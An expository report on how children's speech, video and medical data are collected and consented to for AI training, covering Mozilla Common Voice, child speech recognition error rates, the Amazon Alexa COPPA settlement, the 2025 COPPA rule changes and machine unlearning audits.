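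The main objection is that the parent is paid for data the child provides. The $50 payment gives the parent a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the child. Because that sum matters more to poor families, their children would be more likely to end up in the dataset.

Legal scholars have raised the same worry about parents who make money by posting about their children. Fineman (2023) argues that parents can encourage children to post against their will for the parents' benefit, and that the children who star in these posts lack legal protection. Whelan (2026), in *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy*, stresses that details parents share about a child's illness can be almost impossible to remove from the internet, and proposes a "presumption of privacy" between parent and child.

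Google's videos are different because the company promised not to keep them indefinitely and to delete them on request, so a teenager can undo part of the decision. But deleting a video does not reverse any training already done with it, and a teenager who was never asked may not know that Google has one.

Research ethics guidelines allow payment, but their limits are meant to keep money from distorting parents' decisions to give permission. Under the 2016 CIOMS guidelines, guardians who give permission should be reimbursed only for expenses, though researchers may pay the participant in a way that benefits that person. The ABCD study pays parents partly for being research subjects themselves. Google's project fits this model poorly. The parents did some work filming, but they did it at home with few expenses, and the offer's terms reserved none of the money for the child. The CIOMS guidelines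 cover health research, so they do not bind Google.

Lyu (2026), in *Your Child Is Not a Dataset*, objects to the practice on behalf of the National Youth Rights Association, a US group that campaigns for the rights of people under 18. She wrote in October 2026 that several parents had been using their children's private moments as data for AI, and that children's privacy deserved respect. Google's staged clips are less intrusive, so the complaint about privacy applies less strongly to them, but the complaint about who decides whether to film a child applies fully. The association also campaigns against parents' monitoring of their children and against age limits on social media, so it is unlikely to be satisfied by stricter parental permission or to welcome the age-checking software these videos help to build.

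Paying the teenager and requiring both parent and child to agree would answer much of this objection. A 17-year-old who could consent to an HIV-prevention trial can surely decide whether seven minutes of video is worth $50. The case for letting the child decide is weaker at 13, because money can sway a child at least as easily as a parent, so the parent's power to refuse is a useful check. Biometric Update points to an Ontario privacy law for municipal bodies under which a parent can no longer consent on a child's behalf once the child is 16. Google's rule that a parent must consent for everyone under 18 gives older teenagers less say than that law does.

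## Speech datasets that leave children out

Google had to find parents because software that estimates teenagers' ages needs teenagers' faces. A developer who only needs many voices can use adults' voices. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted voices of every kind for its Common Voice project but got very few from children. Volunteers read sentences aloud into a web page and check one another's recordings, which anyone may use to train software that turns speech into text. By December 2025 the collection had grown to 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025).

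### An age rule with no way to ask parents

Mozilla's terms let children contribute to Common Voice if a parent or guardian consented and supervised. A contributor quoted the terms in *What's the policy on participation of minors?*, a thread on Mozilla's forum. They opened the project to "anyone over the age of 19" and required consent and supervision for anyone aged 19 or under. That limit is higher than any in the privacy laws described earlier, and it meant that an 18-year-old who could legally join a drug trial alone needed a parent or guardian's consent to contribute a recording. Common Voice still required a guardian for children when reviewers for a registry of open projects last assessed it in March 2025, according to Digital Public Goods' *MCV (Common Voice)*.

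The thread began when a teacher of 14- and 15-year-olds asked whether the class could take part. Another contributor asked how Mozilla checked for consent, since the site seemed to have no form or tick-box for it.

In the thread *Building a training data-set of kids voices* (2018), a developer making a reading game for poor children aged 4 to 6 asked how many voices to collect, and a scout leader later offered to record about 30 children aged 4 to 8. Mozilla's staff replied that Mozilla could not collect children's voices. When a contributor pointed out that the terms allowed it with a parent present, a staff member explained that Mozilla had no formal process for gathering consent and probably could not handle hundreds of forms. Another contributor suggested leaving the condition in the terms and not checking, as many online services do. Staff did not want to take the legal risk, and a consent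 mechanism was not on their roadmap for 2020.

A poster in the older thread noticed that Mozilla's published figures still attributed about 5% of the English recordings to speakers under 19, though speakers state their own age, if they state it at all. Mozilla had no record of which teenagers had followed its strict rule about parents. Another poster warned that without proof of permission, Mozilla might later have to delete every clip from a minor.

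The share has barely changed. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, released in March 2026, has 2,574,404 clips in English. The youngest age band is "teens", and the others go up by decade to the nineties. Teens make up 3.2% of speakers and recorded 151,017 clips, which is 5.9% of the total and roughly 220 hours of speech. More than a third of the clips have no age label, and among those that do, the teenage share is 9.1%.

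Even that figure gives little information about children. Forum contributors understood the band to cover everyone under 19, so it probably includes many 18-year-olds, and no band separates an 8-year-old from a 17-year-old. Some children may also be counted as adults. One volunteer checking recordings heard an adult read, then a child read five sentences alone, then the adult again. If they shared an account, the child's clips are labelled with the adult's age.

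Factors other than the age rule also affect who takes part. In Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*, teenagers made 1% of the Catalan recordings, while people in their sixties made 29%. The rule was the same in both languages, so something else must explain the difference, such as which groups heard about the project.

### Why adult voices do not stand in for children's

Children's voices differ from adults' partly because their vocal tracts are shorter. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, so its lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. This is about 500 hertz for a 17-centimetre adult tract and about 700 hertz for a 12-centimetre child's tract. The tract's resonances, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another, so a recogniser trained on adult speech has to identify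 the same vowel with every formant about 40% higher when a child says it.

Children's higher pitch also makes the formants harder to find, because a voiced sound has energy only at multiples of its pitch. A child speaking at 300 hertz produces sound at 300, 600 and 900 hertz, so a formant at 700 falls in a gap. The gaps are much smaller for an adult speaking at 120 hertz.

Children's voices keep changing, which makes them harder for software to correct for than a fixed difference would be. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) lists formants that shift as the vocal tract grows, greater variability and irregular pronunciation among the reasons that commercial speech recognisers do badly with children. For example, the same child may say "wabbit" one minute and "rabbit" the next.

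Children's grammar causes a different kind of mistake. Many recognisers contain a language model, which predicts likely next words and was trained mostly on adults' language. If a four-year-old says "he goed home", the recogniser may write "he got home". This hardly matters in a text message, but a teacher assessing the child's language needs to see "goed".

### Measuring the errors

Researchers measure speech recognisers by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a person's, count the words that the software replaced, left out or inserted, and divide by the number of words in the person's transcript. If a girl says "the dog ran to the park" and the software writes "a dog ran the park", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the rate is two errors in six words, or 33%.

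Inserted words can push the error rate above 100%. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz give the example of a child who said "firetruck", which a speech recogniser transcribed as "why do not you wear". That is five errors for one spoken word, a rate of 500%.

Flasterstein and colleagues put leading speech recognisers' error rates at 40–80% on children's speech, compared with under 10% for the best recognisers on adults. Their article reports a competition that DrivenData, a company that runs data science contests, held with money from the Gates Foundation. The competition ended in April 2026, and DrivenData then retrained the winning approaches on more data and released the models. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the word model's error rate by age.

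| Age | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% |
| 5–7 | 11% |
| 8–11 | 10% |
| 12 and over | 5% |

The oldest group's figure is less reassuring than it looks because its recordings are of individual speech sounds, not teenagers' conversation. The sharp rise below age 5 is easier to trust. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* summarises studies from 2020 and 2022 that found error rates of about 35% for ages 4 to 6 and 20% for ages 6 to 10. The test recordings differ, but the comparison suggests that recognisers have improved much more for schoolchildren than for preschoolers.

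Comparing adults and children in the same recordings is fairer, because the microphone and background noise are the same. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, reports one such comparison with error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5. On another set of recordings, the rates were 14.7% for adults and 15.0% for children. On BabyView-Home, which families recorded with cameras on children's heads, as in SAYCam, the rates were 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children, and were highest for the youngest. Noisy homes therefore account for some of the errors that seem to be caused by children's voices.

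*Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports that speech recognisers had word error rates of 5–24% on Dutch recordings of children reading fluently in near silence. The same recognisers had rates of 70–111% on a noisier set with more reading mistakes, so a company that quotes only the first range would badly mislead a school.

Speech recognisers may make even more errors with children who have disabilities. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) tested recognisers on autism assessments and found more errors for children with more severe autism, whether they were younger or older than 8. *Voice-Controlled Scratch* cites accuracy as low as 50–60% for people with slurred or slow speech, which affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy. Some of these children cannot easily use a keyboard and have the most to gain from speaking to a computer.

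### The child recordings that exist

Researchers have collected children's speech for decades, mostly in schools and laboratories. In MyST, one of the largest collections of children's conversation, American pupils did science investigations in class and then answered a virtual tutor's open-ended questions about what was on the screen. The LDC catalogue entry, *MyST Children's Conversational Speech*, lists 10,496 sessions between 2008 and 2017. In *The JIBO Kids Corpus*, children named letters and digits and explained things to a small social robot.

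Two larger sets appeared in 2026. *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training* (2026) describes one, which DrivenData assembled for its competition from existing collections, including JIBO Kids and TalkBank, an online archive of recorded conversation. The other, *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), matches the old transcripts in TalkBank's child language archive to the right moments in the audio so that developers can train on them.

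| Collection | Children | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| MyST | About 1,300 pupils in grades 3 to 5 | About 400 |
| JIBO Kids | 110 children aged 4 to 7 | 21 |
| Competition data | Ages 3 to 12 and over | 519 |
| CHILDES-Aligned | Ages 6 months to 14 years | 413 |

These hours can't be added together because two of the collections draw on TalkBank and the competition data include JIBO Kids. Even the largest has about a seventh as much speech as the English part of Common Voice. Hours are also a poor measure of variety. SAYCam is nearly as long as the competition data but covers only three infants.

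*Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (2025) cites speech datasets from Australian children aged 3 to 12 and German children aged 3 to 11.

Few of these recordings are as open as Common Voice. MyST is free only for non-commercial use, so the free licence does not cover a company building a reading app for sale. Competitors who wanted the TalkBank recordings had to open an account, submit a request and wait a few days for approval, according to TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*. Some medical data are harder to get. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Pediatric Dataset Raw Audio Data Access* (2025) says that, to protect children's privacy, the published version of a children's voice dataset contains only measurements taken from the sound, and researchers must apply separately for the audio. PhysioNet also says that staff reviewed recordings by hand and left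 out any that contained other people's voices or identifying details.

Licence conditions affect what researchers can find out. The licence for CMU Kids, a Carnegie Mellon University collection of recordings of children reading aloud, forbids passing the recordings to third parties. *PEDBench* (2026), a test of how well software detects pronunciation errors, therefore left commercial recognisers out of the part that uses CMU Kids, because using them would have meant sending the recordings to other companies over the internet.

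The researchers then recorded children themselves, with an ethics board's approval. The consent wording explicitly let them test companies' speech recognisers on the recordings, which solved the earlier problem, but it did not allow public release. They instead published recordings of acted speech and computer-generated speech, and kept the children's recordings as a private test set. Other researchers who want to train a model on children's speech cannot use these recordings and will have to record more children.

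Mozilla releases the Common Voice recordings under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright, and asks users only not to identify speakers or repost the data. It keeps a list of downloaders so that it can follow up on deletion requests. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* set a minimum age of 18 for using the site, which now distributes the data, but this limit doesn't control whose voices are in the recordings. If Mozilla had built its parental consent mechanism, it would have been asking parents to let almost anyone use their child's voice for almost any purpose.

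### How far adaptation closes the gap

A developer with little child speech can take a recogniser trained on adults and train it further on children's recordings (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning is cheap. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best competition entries cost $50–$250 in computing and took a day or two to train. The winners' error rate on the word task was about 19%, less than half that of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, and of KidWhisper, which its developers had already trained on children's speech.

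Only part of that gain came from the children's recordings. Kotaro Watanabe, who won the word task, reported that fine-tuning cut the error rate of Parakeet, another recogniser, from 32.0% to 23.5%. Switching to a different recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, and averaging several fine-tuned versions lowered it to 18.9%. Much of the improvement in recognising children may therefore come from better recognisers for adults. The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* reports a smaller benefit from fine-tuning Whisper, a 12–30% reduction in errors.

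Fine-tuning did little for noisy classrooms. Parakeet's error rate there went from 56.8% to 56.1%, and Watanabe's best combination still got 48.4% of words wrong. Fine-tuning helped the youngest children more, but they still lagged behind older ones. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a reading tutor in Mali for Bambara, one of the country's main languages. The team cut the error rate for under-10s from 56% to 29%, but the system still recognized older children's speech much more accurately. The team had only 93 test utterances from under-10s, compared with 527 from children aged 10 to 15, and everyone who tried the app in schools was 10 or older.

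For the youngest children, developers have to build software that recognises speech sounds instead of words. *BabAR* (2026) describes one such system, fine-tuned on young children's speech. Its error rate was about 42%, compared with more than 120% for existing systems. Speech-sound recognisers have error rates under 10% on adults reading in quiet conditions. *BabAR* attributes part of the remaining gap to sound categories that linguists designed for adults, a problem that more recordings alone would not fix.

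Synthetic speech offers a way to train on children's voices without recording any. A cruder method, which several winners used, is to alter real recordings by raising the pitch, stretching them or adding noise. Mitchell DeHaven, who shared the prize for noisy classrooms, had an AI model list words that speech therapists use to diagnose problems, then had a speech generator read them aloud. He published no comparison without the synthetic words, so it is unclear whether they helped. Shiqi Li won the same prize without altering any recordings.

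Synthetic speech is useful for sharing because it contains no real child's voice, as the *PEDBench* release demonstrates. It works less well as a substitute for real recordings. A generator can convincingly imitate a four-year-old only if it has been trained on the speech of four-year-olds, and raising the pitch of an adult's voice does not add a child's hesitations, half-finished words or errors such as "goed". The competition rules allowed outside data, yet the winners relied almost entirely on the recordings that DrivenData provided. Flasterstein and colleagues take this as a sign of how little good child speech data there is, and think that new recordings or transcripts of younger children, certain dialects and noisy settings would help most.

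### Why there is so little

The cost of asking parents for permission best explains why Common Voice leaves children out. Mozilla's staff gave this reason at a time when people were offering them children's recordings. They were also worried about legal risk, but that risk came from accepting children without a parent's consent, so a cheap way to obtain consent would have removed much of it.

Researchers who built collections specifically from children had already found willing schools and families, so the difficulty of getting permission explains less about why other developers have so few of these recordings. The main reason is limits on sharing. In a talk at SciPy (2026), a scientific programming conference, the competition's organisers described children's speech as sensitive and difficult to collect and share. They had planned to retrain the winning models on sensitive recordings as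 well, and to release only the models. Other developers could then use the models, but they couldn't check the data or train a different kind of model. Sharing limits are partly a matter of consent too, because the *PEDBench* team could have asked families about public release, though an unknown number of parents would have refused.

There is strong evidence that transcription is also an obstacle, though a more mundane one. Only about 45% of the 227,567 utterances in MyST are transcribed, according to its LDC entry, so more than half are of limited use for ordinary training. According to *Child Speech Word & Phonetic ASR Challenge* (Chung, 2026), people had newly transcribed a substantial part of the competition data. Much of the growth in 2026 therefore came from work on old recordings, which didn't require asking new families for permission. Software may reduce this labour. The Dutch researchers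 found that when a recogniser's output matched the sentence a child was supposed to read, the match was almost always right, even for a recogniser that got 70% of words wrong overall. A team could accept those sentences automatically and pay people to transcribe the rest.

Young children are also hard to record, which helps explain the shortage of speech from preschoolers more than from schoolchildren. The JIBO Kids team spent two years collecting 21 hours from 110 children, about 11 minutes each. But MyST gathered about 400 hours by giving older pupils something to talk about for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. The difficulty of recording helps explain why recognisers are worst at ages 3 and 4, but not why Common Voice has so few 12-year-olds, who can read a sentence from a screen as well as most adults.

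The evidence that developers consider the market too small is weak. The competition depended on a charity's money, which suggests that companies were not paying for open children's data. But Nexdata, a data seller, advertises 10,000 hours of recordings in its *Multilingual Children Speech Data*, nearly twenty times the competition's total. If the advertisement is accurate, children's speech is less scarce for companies that can pay than for academics and volunteers. Companies with popular voice products may not need to buy any, because children talk to those products at home, as they did to Amazon's Alexa.

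## Amazon's Alexa recordings and the US rule on training AI with children's data

Amazon collected children's speech without recruiting them, because they talked to its voice assistant, Alexa, at home. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's recordings too long and had not fully deleted them when parents asked. The dispute was about what a company may do with children's data after a parent has agreed to its collection, including whether it may train AI on that data.

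The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA, the online privacy law for children under 13. In 2019, groups including the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay asked the FTC to investigate Amazon, according to EPIC (2023), a US privacy organisation. The FTC voted 4–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department, which filed it in federal court.

### What Amazon kept

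When someone says "Alexa" or another wake word, Amazon's Echo speaker starts recording, and Amazon saves the request as an audio file and a written transcript. In May 2018 the company launched an Echo for children, along with audio books, games and parental controls. To use these products, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had a profile by 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023).

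If each of those children had made a single three-second request, the recordings would last about 670 hours, more than the 519 hours DrivenData assembled for its speech competition. Amazon's actual total was presumably many times larger than 670 hours.

The Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default, even when a child had not used the profile for years. Amazon said it kept them to answer children's requests, let parents review them and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The department replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon added a setting that deletes recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months, but it left indefinite storage as the default.

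When a parent deleted a child's recording, both the play button and the written text disappeared from the screen. But until mid-2019, according to the department, Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcript, which it could still use to improve its products, and did not tell the parent. For about a year, 30,000 employees could listen to Alexa users' recordings, though half of them had no business reason to.

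Children's recordings were worth keeping because children speak differently from adults. The department described the recordings as "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children". Few developers had comparable recordings, which is one reason speech recognisers make more errors with children than with adults.

Amazon said it disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. The case settled without an admission, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

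The department accused Amazon of violating COPPA by keeping recordings too long, misleading parents about deletion and failing to delete transcripts, but not by failing to get parents' consent. Amazon had profiles for 800,000 children because parents wanted the product and set up profiles to use it, whereas Mozilla's staff had doubted that they could handle a few hundred consent forms. Permission is much easier to get when it comes with something a parent already wants. It is also less informative, since a parent setting up a speaker to play bedtime stories may give little thought to speech recognition research.

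### Which services COPPA covers

The COPPA rule, the FTC's regulation under the Act, has been in force since 2000. It applies to commercial websites and online services that are directed to children under 13, or whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC judges whether a service is directed to children from evidence such as its marketing and the age of its audience.

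An operator has "actual knowledge" only if it knows that a user is a child, not if it merely should have guessed. A service for the general public has no duty to investigate its visitors' ages, but it has actual knowledge if, for example, another company sends it a signal that a particular user is a child.

In 2022, Amazon could tell from a profile with a 2016 birth date that a six-year-old was speaking. If the same girl asked the ordinary Echo in the kitchen to play a song, Amazon would store her request under her parent's account. Unless something revealed her age to Amazon, COPPA probably would not cover that recording, and the company could treat it like an adult's, including when training AI.

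If a service attracts children but isn't aimed mainly at them, its operator may ask each visitor's age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. The operator has to ask neutrally, without presetting an age or hinting that a higher one would be better.

The Act's wording also limits it in other ways. It regulates information collected online from a child, so it does not clearly cover a video that a parent uploads. It applies to commercial services, so it usually does not cover a university's research website. It also does not protect users aged 13 to 17.

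### How a parent agrees, and what a parent can undo

A covered service must notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. In the *Federal Register*, the FTC (2025) describes several acceptable ways to check that the person consenting is the parent.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Payment card or account | The parent uses a card or payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction. Since the 2025 amendments, the service no longer has to charge anything. |
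| Photo identification | Software checks the parent's identity document and compares it with a picture of the parent's face, and a trained person confirms the match. The service must then promptly delete both images. |
| Personal questions | The parent answers multiple-choice questions that a child of 12 or under in the household could not reasonably answer. |
| Email or text message | The parent replies to a message, and the service takes a further step, such as sending a confirmation. |

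The last method is the simplest, but a service may use it only if it does not disclose children's information to others. A company that wants to pass recordings to an AI developer therefore has to use one of the more demanding checks, which can put parents off. An organisation that certifies companies' compliance with COPPA told the FTC that when a service offers the card method, parents use it at most 11% of the time, even if they know the charge will be refunded. Some of the other parents may have chosen a different method, so this figure does not measure how many gave up.

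Under COPPA, parents who have consented can find out what types of information a service has collected from their child, have it deleted, and stop further use or collection. The law does not require the child's assent. Even with a parent's consent, a service may not make a child hand over more personal information than an activity reasonably needs.

Under an exception for voice recordings, a service can answer a child's spoken request without a parent's consent if it collects nothing else, uses the recording only for that request and deletes it immediately afterwards. A voice-controlled game could work this way, but its developer would need a parent's consent to keep the recordings for training a better speech recogniser.

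### What changed in 2025

The FTC published an amended rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. It postponed proposals about schools because the Department of Education planned to change its own privacy regulations.

The rule already treated a recording or photograph of a child as personal information. It now also covers biometric identifiers, which are measurements that software can use to recognise a person. The FTC's examples include fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates, which are lists of numbers that face recognition software computes from a photo. A company that deletes a child's recordings but keeps the child's voiceprint therefore still holds personal information.

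The FTC had proposed a broader definition that included any data derived from a voice or face. It dropped derived data from the definition because some of it cannot identify anyone. A table of average vowel frequencies for seven-year-olds, for example, should fall outside the rule, even though a developer could use it to improve a speech recogniser.

A company may keep children's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting them. The FTC has long interpreted the rule as forbidding indefinite storage, and argued this against Amazon, but the ban is now explicit. In 2025 a violation could cost a company up to $53,088, according to Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog.

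The third important change is that a service must ask parents separately for consent to disclose their child's data to third parties, and parents must give that consent by a distinct action. Parents could already agree to the collection of the data without agreeing to its disclosure. Before asking, the service must tell the parent who will receive the data, by name or category, and why. It cannot deny a child access because the parent said no to disclosure.

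A disclosure needs no separate consent if it is "integral" to the service, meaning that the service needs it to provide what the customer asked for. In the explanation published with the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing children's information "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral, and neither is disclosure for advertising or payment. This is how the FTC will interpret "integral", though a court could read the word differently.

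### Sharing the data and training one's own model

Suppose a company sells a talking bear. A seven-year-old asks it why the sky is blue, and the company sends the recording to an AI developer, whose model produces the answer. The bear cannot reply without this step, so the disclosure is integral to the service and the parent's general consent covers it. If the developer also keeps the recording to train its next model, the company needs separate consent from the parent, and the child can still use the bear if the parent refuses.

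If the bear company instead trains its own model, it discloses nothing to a third party, so the requirement for separate consent does not apply. The FTC had proposed to ban keeping children's data for "any secondary purpose", and an advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count. The FTC replied that companies can collect data for more than one purpose, including improving their service, as long as they list each purpose in their online notice with a business need and a deletion timeframe. It then removed "any secondary purpose" from the rule.

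| | Another company trains on the data | The service trains its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent | Separate from consent to collection | Part of the general consent to collection and use |
| If the parent objects only to training | The child can still use the service | The rule does not require a separate choice |
| What the service must explain | Who receives the data and for what purpose | The purpose, the business need and when it will delete the data |

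When the Amazon settlement came out, Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA did not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The ban is on keeping data forever, though people could easily take his statement as a ban on training. A company can probably comply if it tells parents that it trains on their children's requests, deletes the recordings after a reasonable period, and deletes them sooner if asked.

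In-house training arguably deserves more lenient treatment, because the recordings stay with a company that the parent chose and children benefit if the bear understands them better. But many people within one company can have access to the data, as 30,000 Amazon employees did to Alexa recordings. A parent is also unlikely to care much whether the model that learns from her son's voice belongs to the bear company or to its supplier. The FTC's wording seems broad enough to let a company use recordings from the bear to train a model for a different product if it discloses that purpose, although the FTC did not discuss such a case.

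Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, wanted the FTC to say that companies should de-identify and aggregate most, if not all, of the children's data they use for machine learning. The FTC did not adopt this proposal.

The different treatment also affects who can build software for children. A company with a popular children's product can train on its users' speech with one general consent. A university or small developer that wants the same recordings needs the company to ask parents again, by a stricter method, and probably gets a smaller and less representative sample. Separate consent gives parents a real choice, but it also makes children's speech more likely to stay with the companies that already have it.

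### What the rule leaves unclear

Data Protection Report lists three questions about AI that the FTC did not answer. One is whether the comment about consent applies to data that companies collected before the amended rule took effect. A company that gave an AI developer its 2022 recordings today could argue that it had satisfied the rule in force when it collected them. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the disclosure would happen now and parents who signed up in 2022 would not have received the separate request that the rule now requires.

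It is also unclear what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the company has trained a model. COPPA lets the parent stop "further use" of a child's information, which clearly covers deleting the recording and leaving it out of future training. It is much less clear whether running the finished model counts as further use of the recording, and the FTC has not addressed the question.

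It remains unclear how the duty to delete applies to training data. Developers often reuse old data for each new model, so a company could always say that it still needs the recordings. The rule requires every company to set a time limit, which in principle prevents indefinite retention, but the FTC gave no maximum. If a company chose ten years, an official would have to argue that this was longer than reasonably necessary.

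DrivenData's organisers planned to train speech recognisers on sensitive recordings of children and publish only the recognisers. Under COPPA, disclosure means releasing personal information in identifiable form. A speech recogniser does not normally identify the people whose recordings it was trained on, so publishing one would need no separate consent. That could change if someone found a way to extract a child's words from the model.

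### Enforcement since the deadline

In August 2026, four months after the compliance date, TikTok and its parent company ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million over children's privacy, one of the largest settlements of its kind (Stimson, *TikTok agrees to pay $400 million*, 2026). The government had accused TikTok of letting children aged 12 and under bypass "Kids Mode", a setting that would have restricted data collection (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026).

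On 21 September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported the ruling, which puts the August deal in doubt.

The TikTok case is a poor test of the new requirements. CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued in 2024, so the suit could not have relied on duties the FTC created a year later. The charges concerned how TikTok collected children's data, and the case does not settle when a company needs separate consent for AI training.

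### Deleting a recording after a model has learned from it

When a developer trains a speech recogniser, each recording slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting the recording later does not undo those changes. A regulator can let the company keep the model or order the company to destroy it as well.

Amazon had to accept the harsher outcome, an order to destroy algorithms, in a separate case that the FTC announced the same day over customers' videos from Ring, its home security camera company. Fortune (2023) called Amazon the highest-profile target of such an order so far and named three earlier ones: Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data; Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app; and Kurbo, a weight-management app for children.

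The terms for Alexa were milder. They are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon must delete the information in a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child comes back. After deleting a child's data, it may not use them to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes AI models. But the next sentence allows it to go on using any data product it made before the deletion. (The clause gives the wrong section numbers for deletions that parents request, apparently by mistake. The FTC described the ban as covering them.)

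For example, suppose a boy talked to Alexa in 2020, Amazon trained a model on his requests in 2021, and his mother asked Amazon to delete them in 2024. Amazon could not include his recordings in the training data for a 2025 model, but it could keep the 2021 model. It could apparently also build the 2025 model by training the old one further on other people's speech, and some of what the old model learned from the boy would then carry over.

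Destroying a model would remove the company's gain from the unlawful storage. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2023) wrote for three of the FTC's commissioners that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law" and that data for improving algorithms must be "lawfully collected and lawfully retained". Yet the order let Amazon keep what its models had already learned. The $25 million fine is unlikely to have made up for that, since Amazon takes in that much in about 35 minutes at the revenue the Justice Department gave, more than $380 billion a year.

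There are also good reasons not to destroy a model. Alexa learned from millions of adults whose data the charge about children did not cover, and a replacement trained without children's speech would understand children less well. The parents in this case had created the profiles, so Amazon could lawfully keep the recordings for some time, and some of the training must have happened then. The argument for destruction is stronger when a company never had a parent's permission, because then all of its training on the children's data was improper.

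### Checking that a model has forgotten a child

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without destroying the model. The surest method is to train a new model on everything except the child's data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large system, and the company would have to repeat it for every family that asked. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data.

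*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether a model still retains someone's data, describes the roles of the person who wants the data removed, the company that changes the model, and an auditor who tests whether any trace remains. According to *SMS* (2025), a good test should detect the person's data in the original model, find none in the changed one, and leave the model as useful as before.

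One way to test unlearning is to check only the model's outputs. Suppose the original speech recogniser gets 8% of the words wrong on a girl's old recordings and 15% wrong on new recordings of similar children. After unlearning, it should get about 15% wrong on hers too. But the company could produce the same figure by adding a step that garbles the transcripts of her recordings, without removing anything the model had learned from them.

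In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested a deception of this general type, which makes a model's outputs look right without any unlearning inside the model. It succeeded about 97% of the time. They then built a test that compares how the original and changed models process the deleted examples at intermediate stages, before either gives an answer. The test also runs similar examples that stayed in the training data, so that a general change in the model is not mistaken for forgetting. It was correct 95–99% of the time and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

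These results are more encouraging for auditors than for parents. An outsider cannot run the better test because it requires access to the internals of both models, which a company would normally give only to a regulator or under a court order. One girl's requests are also a tiny part of the speech of 800,000 children, so they may have changed the model too little for any test to detect, before or after deletion. In that case, the harm to her from keeping the model is probably small too. Amazon's gain came from all of the children together, and removing one child at a time barely reduces it.

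Passing such a test would also not show whether copies of the recordings remained elsewhere. The Justice Department alleged that Amazon found in February 2018 that it was still storing location data that Alexa users had asked it to delete. By October it wrongly believed it had fixed the problem, and it kept finding new failures until early 2022. If ordinary files are that hard to track down, a parent has reason to want an outside check on both the storage and the model. Zhou and colleagues' test of the model would require Amazon to keep the old version, with the child's data still in it, until the auditor had finished.

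## Hospital scans used without asking, and the shortage of children in medical AI data

A hospital that X-rays a child may later remove the name from the image and release it for training AI, often without telling the family. Parents who set up Alexa profiles, by contrast, knew that Amazon was recording their children. Hospitals usually don't need a parent's signature to release scans this way, so consent rules should be less of an obstacle for them than for Mozilla. Yet children are scarcer in public collections of medical scans than teenagers are in Common Voice.

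In public medical imaging datasets that gave patients' ages, only 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, according to *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets*, a review by Hua, Heller and colleagues published in Nature Health in April 2026.

### Counting the children

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, describes how the team looked for the data that a typical AI researcher would find. They read 46 papers from a specialist conference on medical imaging and found that 37 used public datasets. They then searched the kinds of source those papers used, which were scan archives, machine-learning competitions, standard test sets and frequently cited datasets. They kept only datasets that anyone could download without the owner's approval.

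Some datasets listed every patient's age. Others gave age bands, an average in a published paper, or a statement that all patients were adults. The team counted everyone under 18 as a child.

The published review covers 203 datasets. A third had no information on patients' ages, and 135 had enough to estimate the share of children. Only five contained children alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. The shortage of children varied widely by type of scan, as figures in Cincinnati Children's *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) show.

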